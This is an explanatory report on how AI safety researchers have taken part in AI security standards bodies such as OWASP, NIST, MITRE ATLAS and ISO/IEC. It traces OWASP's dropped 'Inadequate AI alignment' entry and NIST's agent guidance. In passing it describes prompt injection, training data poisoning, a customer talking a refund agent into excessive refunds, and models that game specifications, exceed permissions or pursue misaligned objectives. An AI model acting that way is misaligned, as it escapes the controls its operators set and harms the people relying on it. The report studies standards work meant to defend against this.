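# AI safety researchers in AI security standards bodies, and what their participation has won

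## The bodies that write AI security standards, and how to tell whether a provision was won

AI security standards tell organisations how to protect AI systems, and the data and software around them, from attack and misuse. Several bodies write them. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community of software security specialists. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish joint standards as ISO/IEC. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards consortium OASIS Open. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit association that keeps a public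 registry of providers' security assessments. Most of what these bodies write concerns everyday problems, such as a chatbot that leaks customer records.

AI safety researchers work on a different worry, that advanced AI could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a weapon that kills large numbers of people, or by acting against the people in charge of it. Since 2023 some of them have joined working groups at these bodies or submitted comments on drafts. It is hard to establish whether this has changed the documents, because incidents, security vendors and governments also influence them.

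### What a standard does

ISO and IEC formally define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (ISO, *Consumers and Standards*). Consensus here means general agreement, without sustained opposition on any substantial issue from an important part of the interests concerned, but it does not require unanimity. Much of what security people call a standard would not meet this definition.

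A standard gives people shared terms, so that a buyer and a supplier mean the same thing by "data poisoning" (corrupting the data a model learns from). It also lists threats, or safeguards against them. A safeguard is called a *control* if it is specific enough for an organisation to implement and an auditor to check. For example, "a person approves every deletion before it happens" is a control, but "take care with agents" is too vague to be one.

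Standards are voluntary until somebody with power refers to them. ISO describes three ways a law can do this. It can cite a dated edition, cite whichever edition is the latest, or point to an official register and presume that products meeting a registered standard comply with the law. Under the "latest edition" method, whoever revises the standard also revises what the law requires, which is a good reason to want a place on the committee. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC are drafting *prEN 18282*, a standard on cybersecurity for AI systems that could acquire legal weight. Its catalogue entry refers to the EU AI Act but marks the draft as "not harmonised", so companies cannot yet rely on it to show compliance.

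Contracts and audits can also make a standard compulsory in practice, without legislation. If a customer buys only from certified suppliers, a supplier has to meet the standard to sell to that customer.

### Lists, catalogues, frameworks, standards and certificates

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is an *awareness list*. It ranks the security problems that developers should know about when building on large language models (LLMs). Steve Wilson, a software executive, wrote the first draft alone over a weekend in spring 2023. A team with more than 100 active contributors then cut over 45 proposed vulnerabilities to ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. The US health department had already cited a draft in an advisory that July, so even a list with no formal standing can gain official attention quickly. OWASP describes its older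 Top 10, for application security in general, as primarily an awareness document and as the "bare minimum" for anyone who wants a coding or testing standard, but organisations have used it as a de facto standard since 2003.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques. It sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (the attacker's aim at a given stage) and techniques (the means), and includes mitigations and case studies. According to a talk summary from DAU, the US Defense Acquisition University, the entries draw on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams, which attack systems to test them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, counted more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies from one collaboration with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase.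 Defenders can use the catalogue to anticipate attacks, but nobody is required to act on it.

A *voluntary framework* is broader. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offers a general method for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, which each organisation adapts to its own case. NIST also publishes *profiles*, which apply a general framework to one technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile, for example, covers systems that produce text or images.

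*Overlays* are more specific. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to one kind of system. According to NIST, an overlay's writers pick the relevant controls, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance for implementers and fill in the values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents (AI systems that take actions as well as produce text), groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. In a discussion draft for predictive models, NIST (2026) assumed that the organisation already had the "moderate" baseline, a standard package of SP 800-53 controls, so the overlay adds to ordinary security.

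ISO/IEC 27090 is a *formal standard*, meaning that experts drafted it and national bodies voted on it. ISO and IEC published it on October 14, 2026, to help organisations deal with security threats specific to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO's description includes data poisoning and model theft among these threats.

None of this gives a company a certificate, and even ISO leaves certification against its standards to external bodies. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a certification scheme for AI services, described in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about how its service implements the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's catalogue of AI controls, and no outside auditor checks the answers. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which can extend a certificate the company already holds under ISO/IEC 27001 (information security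 management) or ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management). Results from both levels go into a public registry that buyers can consult. A new clause in the matrix can therefore become a question that a supplier has to answer, which is probably the most direct way for a written clause to change what companies do.

### Who may take part and who decides

Taking part in most of these bodies is easy, but getting a vote is much harder. OWASP's generative AI project does not require contributors to be OWASP members (OWASP, *Becoming a Project Contributor*). It makes most decisions by "lazy consensus", which means a proposal stands if nobody in the community objects within a period of at least 72 hours. When the project holds a vote, only initiative leads, the core management team and the board have binding votes (OWASP, *Project Governance*).

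Anyone who signs a contributor agreement can contribute to CoSAI, whether or not they are a sponsor. A governing board must approve official publications. Each sponsoring organisation has one vote on the board, and the technical steering committee has one representative. That committee advises the board and reserves appointed seats for academic, non-profit and government bodies. A safety non-profit could therefore argue about a publication's technical content without having a direct vote on whether it is published.

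The ISO process is the slowest and most formal, and an international standard takes about three years on average. A simple majority of a committee's participating national bodies must approve a new project, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts write the draft as independent specialists, not as national delegates. Countries then vote on the draft and again on the final text. Each vote requires two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast against. Non-governmental organisations are one of the seven categories into which ISO sorts its experts, so the rules allow for people with a public-interest motive. Experts usually still join through a national standards body.

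NIST takes comments from anyone and then decides by itself what to print.

| Body | Who may contribute | Who decides | What it publishes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Anyone | Initiative leads, core team and board | Awareness lists, guides | Nobody directly |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone may propose entries; partner companies fund and join projects | MITRE | Catalogue of attack techniques | Nobody |
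| NIST | Anyone may comment | NIST | Frameworks, profiles, controls, overlays | Private firms: nobody. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 |
| ISO/IEC | Experts, mostly through national bodies | National bodies, by vote | Formal standards | Those whom a law or contract refers to the standard |
| CoSAI | Anyone who signs the contributor agreement | Board of sponsors | Papers, guidance, tools | Nobody |
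| Cloud Security Alliance | Volunteers in working groups | The Alliance | Controls matrix, certification scheme | Companies that seek a listing |

### Where ordinary security ends

Most entries in these documents cover *conventional application threats*, which are threats to the organisation that builds or runs an AI application. The standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Other examples are data leakage and tampered software components.

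A *catastrophic-risk provision* is a clause that does at least one of the following:

- it names mass-casualty misuse of AI, or loss of control over it;
- it treats the AI system itself as a possible adversary;
- it requires protection of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) against state attackers.

The test applies to what a clause contains, not to any good it might do by accident. Three cases show why this distinction matters.

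A criminal who copies a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model. This is a loss of property for the owner, and a clause against it addresses a conventional threat. OWASP's 2023 list included Model Theft in tenth place. CoSAI's founding document, the *OP Charter* (2024), also puts model theft in scope and does not specify the thief. Such a clause would go beyond conventional threats only if its text tied the theft to something like weapons that could kill on a large scale.

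Protecting the same weights from a state's intelligence service takes many of the same controls, such as limits on who can reach the files, but they have to be far stronger. That is why RAND, a US research institute, grades protection for weights by the attacker it can withstand. A general instruction to protect the weights still counts as conventional, even if a diligent company follows it well enough to keep a state out. To count as more than conventional, a clause has to require protection of frontier models against that class of attacker. This strict reading will exclude some clauses whose writers may have had states in mind, but a looser one would include nearly every sentence about access control.

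The hardest case is an agent that exceeds its permissions when nobody has attacked it. OWASP has covered this since 2023 under the name Excessive Agency. In OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* the vulnerability is one that allows damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The triggers it gives are a model that makes things up, perhaps after a badly written prompt, and prompt injection. The root causes are too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and the remedies follow from them: an assistant that summarises email should have no ability to send it, and a person should approve any high-impact action. All of that would restrain an agent with aims of its own as well. The entry nonetheless describes a malfunction, not an adversary, and so it counts as conventional. (OWASP's later term "rogue agent", for an agent that departs from its intended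 purpose through compromise or through its own behaviour, sits closer to the line.)

In January 2026, NIST asked the public about the security of AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks through hostile data and deliberately planted backdoors from the risk that *uncompromised* models threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. Its examples are models that exhibit specification gaming (they meet the letter of a goal and defeat its purpose) or "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Here the threat comes from the model's own objectives, and in a guideline this wording would count as a catastrophic-risk provision. The notice also mentions possible catastrophic harm through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But a request for information contains nothing for a company to implement, so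 the notice shows that the subject had reached NIST, but not what NIST would do about it.

### Present or won

A provision counts as won by safety researchers if it addresses catastrophic risk, someone motivated by safety took part in the process, and there is a documented link between that person's participation and the provision.

A *safety-motivated participant* is a person or organisation whose stated reason for taking part is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. AI companies should be counted separately, because they may fear a catastrophe but also have products to sell and views on what compliance should cost. A *documented link* is public evidence that ties a provision to a participant, such as named authorship, a comment that the standards body adopted, an acknowledgement or a grant.

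These kinds of evidence vary in quality. OWASP lists contributors and reviewers in the work they helped with, which shows that a person took part but usually not which sentence came from them. NIST promised in its request for information to post all relevant comments that arrived on time, without change or redaction, so anyone willing to do the work can compare a proposal with the text NIST later prints. The abstract of NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports what "commenters widely agreed", without crediting anyone in particular. The overlay project also takes feedback through a Slack workspace and by email, where an outsider would find it harder to learn who suggested what.

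Without a link, a provision is weak evidence of influence, even when a safety researcher was in the working group. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

P(provision appears | researcher had influence) ÷ P(provision appears | researcher had none)

If a provision would very likely have appeared without safety researchers' participation, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and its appearance is very weak evidence that they won it. There are good reasons to think that many AI security provisions from these years would have appeared anyway.

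Incidents can lead a standards body to give a risk more weight. Excessive Agency rose from eighth in OWASP's 2023 list to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real-world security incidents for the new ranking, and Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, singled out Excessive Agency as the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly. Agents had been causing damage and the ranking reflected it, so the climb alone doesn't show that safety concerns had gained weight.

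Bargury's company also backs the OWASP project, so commercial demand is a factor too. The project welcomed four new industry sponsors when it announced its 2026 list, and the Cloud Security Alliance presents its certificates as useful in procurement. In covering NIST's questions about agents, CIO Dive noted that many companies had adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws. Such companies want guidance on agents whether or not they have considered catastrophe.

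According to ISO, a national standards project may also begin because a government wants a text it can use in regulation. Sometimes a standards body gives a reason for its work without identifying the people behind it. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST attributed its plan for AI overlays to "stakeholder feedback" at a workshop, but did not name the stakeholders in that passage. NIST added "Super Intelligence" to the overlay project's title on October 20, 2026, because an executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to use that phrase wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". A reader who didn't know about the order might well trace the phrase to safety researchers.

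It can also be a mistake to conclude from a missing record that a researcher had no influence. A suggestion that passes by lazy consensus may leave little behind beyond a name in a list of contributors, and an expert who persuades an ISO working group may get no public credit at all. How much an empty record tells us therefore depends on how thorough the search was and how the body records contributions. A documented link shows that the researcher contributed to a provision, but not that the provision would have been missing otherwise, since the researcher's comment may have repeated what several vendors had already asked for. Showing that the researcher made the difference takes further evidence, such as earlier drafts without the provision or a record of who else had asked for it.

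## The call to join, and the alignment entry that OWASP's first list dropped, 2019 to 2023

People worried about advanced AI were discussing standards bodies four years before OWASP started its list for language models. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Peter Cihon (2019) urged AI researchers and leading AI labs to join existing committees at ISO and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards. Cihon was a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded the work. In 2022, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call, focusing on "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. The two texts share most of their premises. Many of the good objections come from the same writers or from readers who commented under their posts.

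### The case for joining, and the case against

O'Keefe and colleagues thought a plausible plan for advanced AI was to find measures that make catastrophic failures less likely and then get the leading developers to adopt them, for instance by legal mandate. But legislators often don't write technical measures themselves. In the United States, informal networks of experts settle on good practices, a private standards body turns some of these into a standard, and a law may then refer to the standard. If advanced AI is regulated this way, legislators may not find a safety practice that never made it into a standard. O'Keefe and colleagues were describing how regulation tends to happen, not defending it. They also expected standards to bring some benefit without any law, because outsiders can hold developers to them as a minimum, auditors can build on them, and US antitrust law gives competing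 labs some protection when they cooperate on one.

Cihon himself raised the main objection to this in a comment on the 2022 essay *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*. He noted that standards seldom influence a field's leading organisations. They spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else, which raises the minimum, but the most worrying AI systems are likely to come from the leaders. Cihon thought standards could overcome this difficulty, but only if people used them in an unusual way.

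Another, more pessimistic commenter argued that a developer who is going to be safe must do more than any standard asks, so compliance only distracts, and it may slow down careful developers while a careless one wins the race. Somebody replied that the internet runs on shared standards and that leading companies will want to look responsible. The sceptic answered that the internet's protocols have had countless security flaws, but conceded that standards can help with security, which is "more of a standard problem", though they would still distract from alignment (the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend). The concession is important for bodies such as OWASP and NIST because they write about security. A third participant connected the two subjects, suggesting that rules on internet access could limit how quickly an AI agent escapes human control. Security engineers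 would recognise such a rule as an ordinary access restriction, whatever its purpose.

It is also unclear how much harm standards prevent. A reader of *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, Cihon's forum summary of the 2019 report, asked for historical cases in which an international technical standard had prevented a lot of harm at a reasonable cost. The reader could think of weapons prohibitions but no consumer examples. Cihon's report does show that standards spread across countries. For example, international bodies had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, but that doesn't show how much harm the practices prevented.

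A further premise is that nobody else will look after catastrophic risk. Cihon found that ISO's work on AI mostly served market efficiency, while IEEE's mostly addressed ethical concerns. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into ISO's AI work, and none sat on the British one. Cihon also reported that IEEE's working groups had very few volunteers from such organisations, based only on observations of one group and an interview with the chair of another. He attributed the gap to incentives, since companies help to write standards that their customers will ask about, and customers rarely ask how a lab conducts its basic research. Three years later, O'Keefe and colleagues still suspected that people concerned with transformative AI were underrepresented. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024)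 repeats Cihon's description of what the committees work on, but it cites his 2019 report as the source and adds no new evidence on that point.

Cihon proposed that researchers focus only on topics that matter for governing advanced AI and that other participants' incentives would lead them to overlook. Self-driving cars don't qualify, because no manufacturer wants a standard that endangers its own customers. Prompt injection probably doesn't either, since security vendors have strong incentives to work on it. A model that has learned the wrong objectives is a better candidate.

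The people who fill a committee also decide what it works on. If companies have joined to solve their customers' problems, a newcomer's different concern can be ruled out of scope. O'Keefe and colleagues put industry capture first in their list of drawbacks because company employees are so heavily represented in these bodies. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2023), in *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, complained more generally that standards too often serve regulatory capture and interference. She also considered much of what people mean by "value aligned design" neither centred on humans nor plausible. A safety researcher who brings alignment to a committee may therefore meet experts who reject the concept itself, as well as companies that find it inconvenient.

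Cihon listed four things needed to influence such a committee: technical expertise, money, timely information about what the committee is doing, and knowledge of how the institution works. AI researchers had the first two but lacked the others. He sketched a standard they might write, under which a lab would complete a checklist before starting research, covering a precise specification of the system, the steps taken to make it robust, and the methods for checking it. O'Keefe and colleagues saw a growing consensus on such practices. Cihon, commenting on their essay, was less sure. He asked whether safety experts really backed the listed practices and suggested surveying them regularly to find out.

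Even a well-supported practice has to get through a consensus process. One reader of the 2022 essay suggested imagining a standards negotiation with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI threatens humanity, and asking where the disagreements would be. The two sides could probably agree on testing, monitoring and access restrictions, but they would be much less likely to agree on a sentence about why a model might work against its operators. The standard could therefore include the safeguards but omit the reasons for them. O'Keefe and colleagues feared that the procedural guarantees of existing bodies would cause distraction, obfuscation or delay, so they suggested looking into a new standards body devoted to transformative AI, with free documents and very fast updates.

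Timing is an argument both for and against taking part. Cihon wanted researchers to join early, before governments treated AI standards as they had treated those for 5G mobile networks, where companies and states fought over patents and market share. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a field cannot "tack on" standardisation after it has solved its technical problems, because the institutions take years to build. But that slowness is also a reason to stay away, because AI changes quickly. A committee that needs three years to write a standard may finish after people have stopped using the systems it covers. O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that standards bodies can revise their texts faster than legislatures revise laws, but legislatures are slow.

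Finally, the work takes researchers away from research. O'Keefe and colleagues called researchers' time "very valuable" and did not treat committee membership as an obvious good. Cihon proposed that labs, like large companies, employ specialists who follow the committees, circulate drafts, and bring in a researcher for a single meeting when it matters. He thought individuals could do this for the safety community as a whole, and named Tony Barrett's work with NIST as an example. Real influence can take far more effort. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, it placed its own experts on several national committees, which a volunteer with a free evening a week cannot do. Cihon also regarded the effect of such engagement as hard to measure, so a volunteer could not easily tell whether the time had been well spent.

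The case for joining seems strongest where entry is easy, the process is quick, and vendors would otherwise neglect the topic. OWASP's new project met at least the first two conditions in 2023.

### An invitation that drew no comments

In 2023 a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and many worry about AI catastrophe, noticed that OWASP had begun a Top 10 list for applications built on large language models. The reader wrote a short post about it for the forum and copied it to LessWrong, which has a large community of alignment researchers. Neither site appeared to have mentioned the project before.

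The post gave two reasons for alignment researchers to get involved. They could bring their expertise to the security community and its standards process. They could also learn from that community's long experience of writing such standards, looking for vulnerabilities, and applying the "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could fail or be made to fail. The post supplied one of Cihon's four requirements, the timely information that researchers had lacked. Learning from the security community was a way to gain another, institutional knowledge.

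The stored copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum has no comments. The post left no public sign of having recruited anyone, though readers may have joined OWASP's Slack channel without announcing it.

### ChatGPT's part in version 0.1

Steve Wilson drafted the first version alone. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security, describes his literature search in spring 2023. He found plenty of work on AI security in general but little organised around LLMs. He collected the papers and blog posts he could find and used ChatGPT to summarise them. Then he gave it a few examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked for a draft Top 10 on LLMs in the same format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the original OWASP Top 10 in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had generated most of it. Williams encouraged him to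 continue.

ReversingLabs, a software security company, published the ten entries of the first draft:

1. Prompt injections
2. Data leakage
3. Inadequate sandboxing (too little separation between the model and other systems)
4. Unauthorised code execution
5. Server-side request forgery, or SSRF (the model makes requests to resources that should be off limits)
6. Overreliance on what the model produces
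7. Inadequate AI alignment
8. Insufficient access controls (people without authorisation can use the model)
9. Improper error handling (error messages give away sensitive details)
10. Training data poisoning

Several of these entries, though not the one on alignment, resemble entries in lists for ordinary web applications. ReversingLabs noted the resemblance for data leakage, SSRF and access controls, and it probably reflects the examples that Wilson had given ChatGPT.

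The fullest wording of that entry comes from Edward Chopskie (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM*, a post on a security vendor's blog that mislabelled the list as version 0.5. Alignment is inadequate, in this wording, when the LLM's objectives and behaviour do not match the intended use and the mismatch leads to undesired consequences or vulnerabilities. The entry gave three common causes:

- poorly defined objectives, which lead the model to prioritise harmful behaviour;
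- misaligned reward functions or training data (a reward function scores a model's behaviour in training, and so shapes what it learns to do);
- insufficient testing and validation.

Its example was an LLM that helps with system administration. If misaligned, the model could run harmful commands, or prioritise actions that make the system slower or less secure. Chopskie's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with ReversingLabs' one-line definition and with a paraphrase of the causes by the AI newsletter TOPBOTS.

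Wilson's entry is a close call, but it narrowly qualifies as a catastrophic-risk provision on the same reading that included NIST's 2026 wording about "misaligned objectives". Both traced harm to the model's own objectives, with no attacker involved. However, nothing in Wilson's entry concerned mass casualties, and its example involved one company's servers. TOPBOTS illustrated the idea with a model that learns to maximise user engagement and starts to favour polarising answers, which would be a commercial embarrassment for most brands.

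However, the alignment entry should not be credited to safety researchers, even if it closely matches what they would ask for. Wilson, a product executive, had no working group yet. He told ReversingLabs that his reason for the project was that software teams had almost no guidance on the most important threats, which is an ordinary security motive. He may have edited ChatGPT's draft before publishing it, so his account doesn't show whether he or the chatbot came up with the entry. Safety researchers may have had some very indirect influence, because their writing had helped make "alignment" a common word in the kind of text that Wilson collected and that language models learn from, but none of them needed to take part for the word to appear.

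### What replaced the alignment entry

Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people to join the expert group, but he told ReversingLabs that 260 had signed up. The group had given itself eight weeks to finish a first version. By version 0.5, OWASP counted more than 370 members, over 100 of them active contributors. Wilson called the original list a "straw man" and announced that the group had kept and improved half of its entries and replaced the rest with new ones. The entries in version 0.5 are dated July 1, 2023. OWASP's slides date version 1.0 to August 1, and version 1.1 followed on October 16.

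| No. | Version 0.1 (spring 2023) | Version 0.5 (July 2023) | Versions 1.0 and 1.1 (August and October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injections | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Data leakage | Insecure output handling | Insecure output handling |
| 3 | Inadequate sandboxing | Training data poisoning | Training data poisoning |
| 4 | Unauthorised code execution | Denial of service | Model denial of service |
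| 5 | SSRF vulnerabilities | Supply chain | Supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 6 | Overreliance on LLM-generated content | Permission issues | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 7 | **Inadequate AI alignment** | Data leakage | Insecure plugin design |
| 8 | Insufficient access controls | **Excessive agency** | **Excessive agency** |
| 9 | Improper error handling | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| 10 | Training data poisoning | Insecure plugins | Model theft |

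Only four titles from version 0.1 recur in version 0.5: prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. If Wilson's "half" was exact, he must have counted a fifth entry as surviving under another name. He may have seen Permission Issues as the new form of Insufficient Access Controls, or Excessive Agency as the new form of Inadequate AI Alignment. In the second case, the group rewrote the alignment entry rather than dropping it, though the text changed so much that the difference is mostly one of labelling.

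OWASP (2023) defined agency in version 0.5 as an LLM's ability to interface with other systems in order to take actions. Unless something restricts that ability, any undesirable operation of the model can turn into an undesirable action, "regardless of the root cause". OWASP kept its examples of causes, such as prompt injection, in the 2025 edition. It advised developers to build the limits into the systems an LLM connects to rather than trust the LLM to restrict itself, just as web developers know not to trust checks that run in the user's browser.

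The entry recommended three safeguards: give the model the fewest permissions it needs, limit the rate at which it can act, and have a person approve every action beforehand. One of its two scenarios was already the email assistant that should be able to read messages but not send them. In the other, a customer service model is instructed to refund no more than one month's fees, but a customer talks it into refunding a hundred years' worth. The remedy is to put the one-month limit into the refund system, which will then reject the larger sum even if the model requests it.

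The same limit would apply to a model that tried to issue huge refunds because of its own objectives. The causes in the definition are only examples, so "any" undesirable operation includes one caused by a model's bad objectives. A safety researcher who cared mainly about containing AI systems could have been fairly satisfied with the entry.

Version 0.5 no longer mentioned that a model's objectives could be wrong. In version 0.1, wrong objectives came from the model's specification and training, and too little testing could let the problem through. Version 0.5 instead covered malfunctions from any cause and had the developer limit the damage. Wilson's original example of an administration assistant shows why this matters. Permission limits will stop an assistant that runs a forbidden command, but one that keeps putting speed ahead of security may never exceed its permissions. Each step looks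 legitimate, so a person approving the steps one at a time could easily miss the pattern. Catching it requires examining what the model tends to do, and the group recommended nothing of that kind under Excessive Agency.

Some related advice survived elsewhere in version 0.5. The entry on training data poisoning recommends red-team exercises and links to research by Anthropic on the subject, and the entry on overreliance recommends regular review of the model's outputs. Sandboxing lost its own entry but remained as a safeguard against poisoned data, with a cross-reference to its old number from version 0.1. Two other passages could look like safety concerns, but neither treats the model as an adversary in its own right. The poisoning entry uses "loss of control" to mean that managers lose control over which data a model collects for training, and the advice on prompt injection is to treat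 the LLM as an untrusted user because an attacker may be steering it.

### Why the group may have dropped it

The announcement of version 0.5 gives no reason for removing the alignment entry, and neither do the later releases, Wilson's chapter, or his interviews with ReversingLabs and Infosecurity Magazine. ReversingLabs also quoted five other people from the security industry. In their published remarks, two discussed overreliance, but none discussed alignment. The explanations that follow are therefore inferences.

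The intended audience is probably the most important factor. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that the list was for software developers trying to embed LLMs in their own applications, not for everyone who uses ChatGPT. Such a developer typically rents a model from a company like OpenAI and can decide what the model may touch, but has no access to its reward function. A warning that a misaligned reward function is dangerous may be true, but the developer can do little about it except be more careful. Excessive Agency recast the problem as one the developer could solve by limiting what the model may touch.

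An alignment entry could fit the working group's charter fairly well. According to version 0.5, the charter was to highlight the top "security and safety issues" for people who build applications with LLMs. In the project's public code repository, OWASP later described the list as covering only LLM application security, and told readers not to confuse it with other frameworks inside and outside the organisation. That description leaves much less room for an alignment entry.

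The selection process also worked against an entry as broad as alignment. In version 1.1, OWASP (2023) reported that members had brainstormed for a month, written up 43 distinct threats (Infosecurity Magazine reported over 45) and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting, after which sub-teams and the public reviewed each entry. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core team, told the magazine that they had weighed how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people use LLM tools. Prompt injection came first because it affects every user of every model. In mid-2023 researchers could demonstrate a prompt injection on a commercial product in minutes, whereas a case of misaligned objectives in a business application was harder to find, even though a model's objectives also matter however people use it. OWASP's account does not include the vote totals, so it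 is unclear whether alignment lost narrowly or whether anyone proposed it again.

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 kept Excessive Agency in eighth place, and the summary now attributed the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, all of which the developer decides. Infosecurity Magazine remarked that Excessive Agency and Overreliance could sound more like psychological biases than technical vulnerabilities, and Wilson defended them as relevant threats because LLMs learn from human language. So the group accepted entries that stretched the usual idea of a vulnerability. Model Theft, new in version 1.0, was more conventional. OWASP summarised its impact as economic losses, a weaker competitive position and possible access to sensitive information, and did not mention what a thief might do with a dangerous model. OWASP returned to misalignment only in its work on AI agents, from 2025.

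### Who was in the room

Version 0.5 names 59 core team members and contributors and lists an employer for most of them. They came from security companies such as Trellix, Snyk and HackerOne, large technology firms including Google, AWS, IBM and Cisco, the LLM developer Cohere, and a few universities. Several specialised in attacking AI systems. Kai Greshake, for example, wrote about indirect prompt injection in work that version 0.5 cites. No listed employer is devoted to catastrophic risk, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is listed.

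The list names only 59 people, some without an affiliation, while Wilson counted 100 or more active contributors at the time. OWASP (2023) gave a figure of over 125 contributors in version 0.9, and more than 440 members in total. In version 1.1 it described their backgrounds only by category: AI companies, security companies, software vendors, cloud and hardware providers, and academia. An employer's name is also a poor guide to motives, since somebody at Google or a university may well have joined out of fear of a catastrophe. The lists therefore show that no safety organisation had a visible presence, but they can't rule out that safety-motivated people took part.

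Better evidence may exist, because the group collaborated on Slack and on GitHub, the site that hosts its repository, where anyone could raise an issue or propose a change. Version 0.5 links to a proposal on insecure plugins in a folder of draft vulnerabilities, and the file name includes Sotiropoulos's name. If the other members filed their ideas the same way, it should be possible to find out who proposed Excessive Agency, and perhaps whether anyone tried to keep alignment on the list.

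A safety researcher who had answered the forum post would have had only weeks to act, because the group replaced half of Wilson's draft about five weeks after announcing the project. Forty-three proposals were competing for ten places, so one more participant might not have saved the alignment entry. A request to add "objectives the model learned in training" to the causes listed under Excessive Agency would have had a better chance, since it would have added only half a line and left the safeguards unchanged.

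## Safety researchers' comments on NIST's AI guidance, 2023 to early 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave NIST 270 days to write several documents on AI, including a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework and guidelines for testing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

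Catastrophic risk was therefore on NIST's agenda before safety researchers commented on any of these documents. The order is enough to explain any mention of biological weapons in them. Details that the order left open, and changes NIST made between drafts, are better evidence of their influence.

### How comments reach NIST

In December 2023, before drafting its guidance, NIST published a request for information, with answers due on February 2, 2024. That spring it released drafts and took comments on them until June 2. It published the final versions on July 26, the day of the order's deadline. Tech Policy Press's *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* called the rollout "down-to-the-wire". The guidelines on misuse of dual-use models took longer. NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on January 15, 2025. Comments on the second draft closed on March 15,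 according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

People could also take part more directly, through a public working group on generative AI that NIST ran in a shared online workspace, and through a consortium of outside organisations that it set up alongside its new US AI Safety Institute. The working group covered only four topics: governance, content provenance (where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. A member who wanted to discuss the security of model weights would have had to raise it under one of these. NIST wrote in the finished Generative AI Profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), that its suggested actions mainly address the same four topics.

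Written comments are the easiest contributions to trace, because they carry a date and many organisations publish their own.

### What the safety groups asked for

Two and a half weeks before the order, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a non-profit that works on risks from frontier AI, published *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that AI developers should borrow "defence in depth" from cybersecurity and nuclear power, so that safety never depends on a single layer of protection. It recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, decide which parts of the AI Risk Management Framework mattered most for frontier AI and then write a detailed catalogue of controls. AI had no equivalent of NIST's SP 800-53, which listed about 1,000 controls for ordinary cybersecurity.

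Ee and colleagues also proposed expanding MITRE ATLAS, which listed attacks on AI models, with a similar catalogue of attacks that people could carry out using AI models. They suggested restricting access to the new catalogue because it might help attackers, but that would be hard to reconcile with how openly most of these bodies publish.

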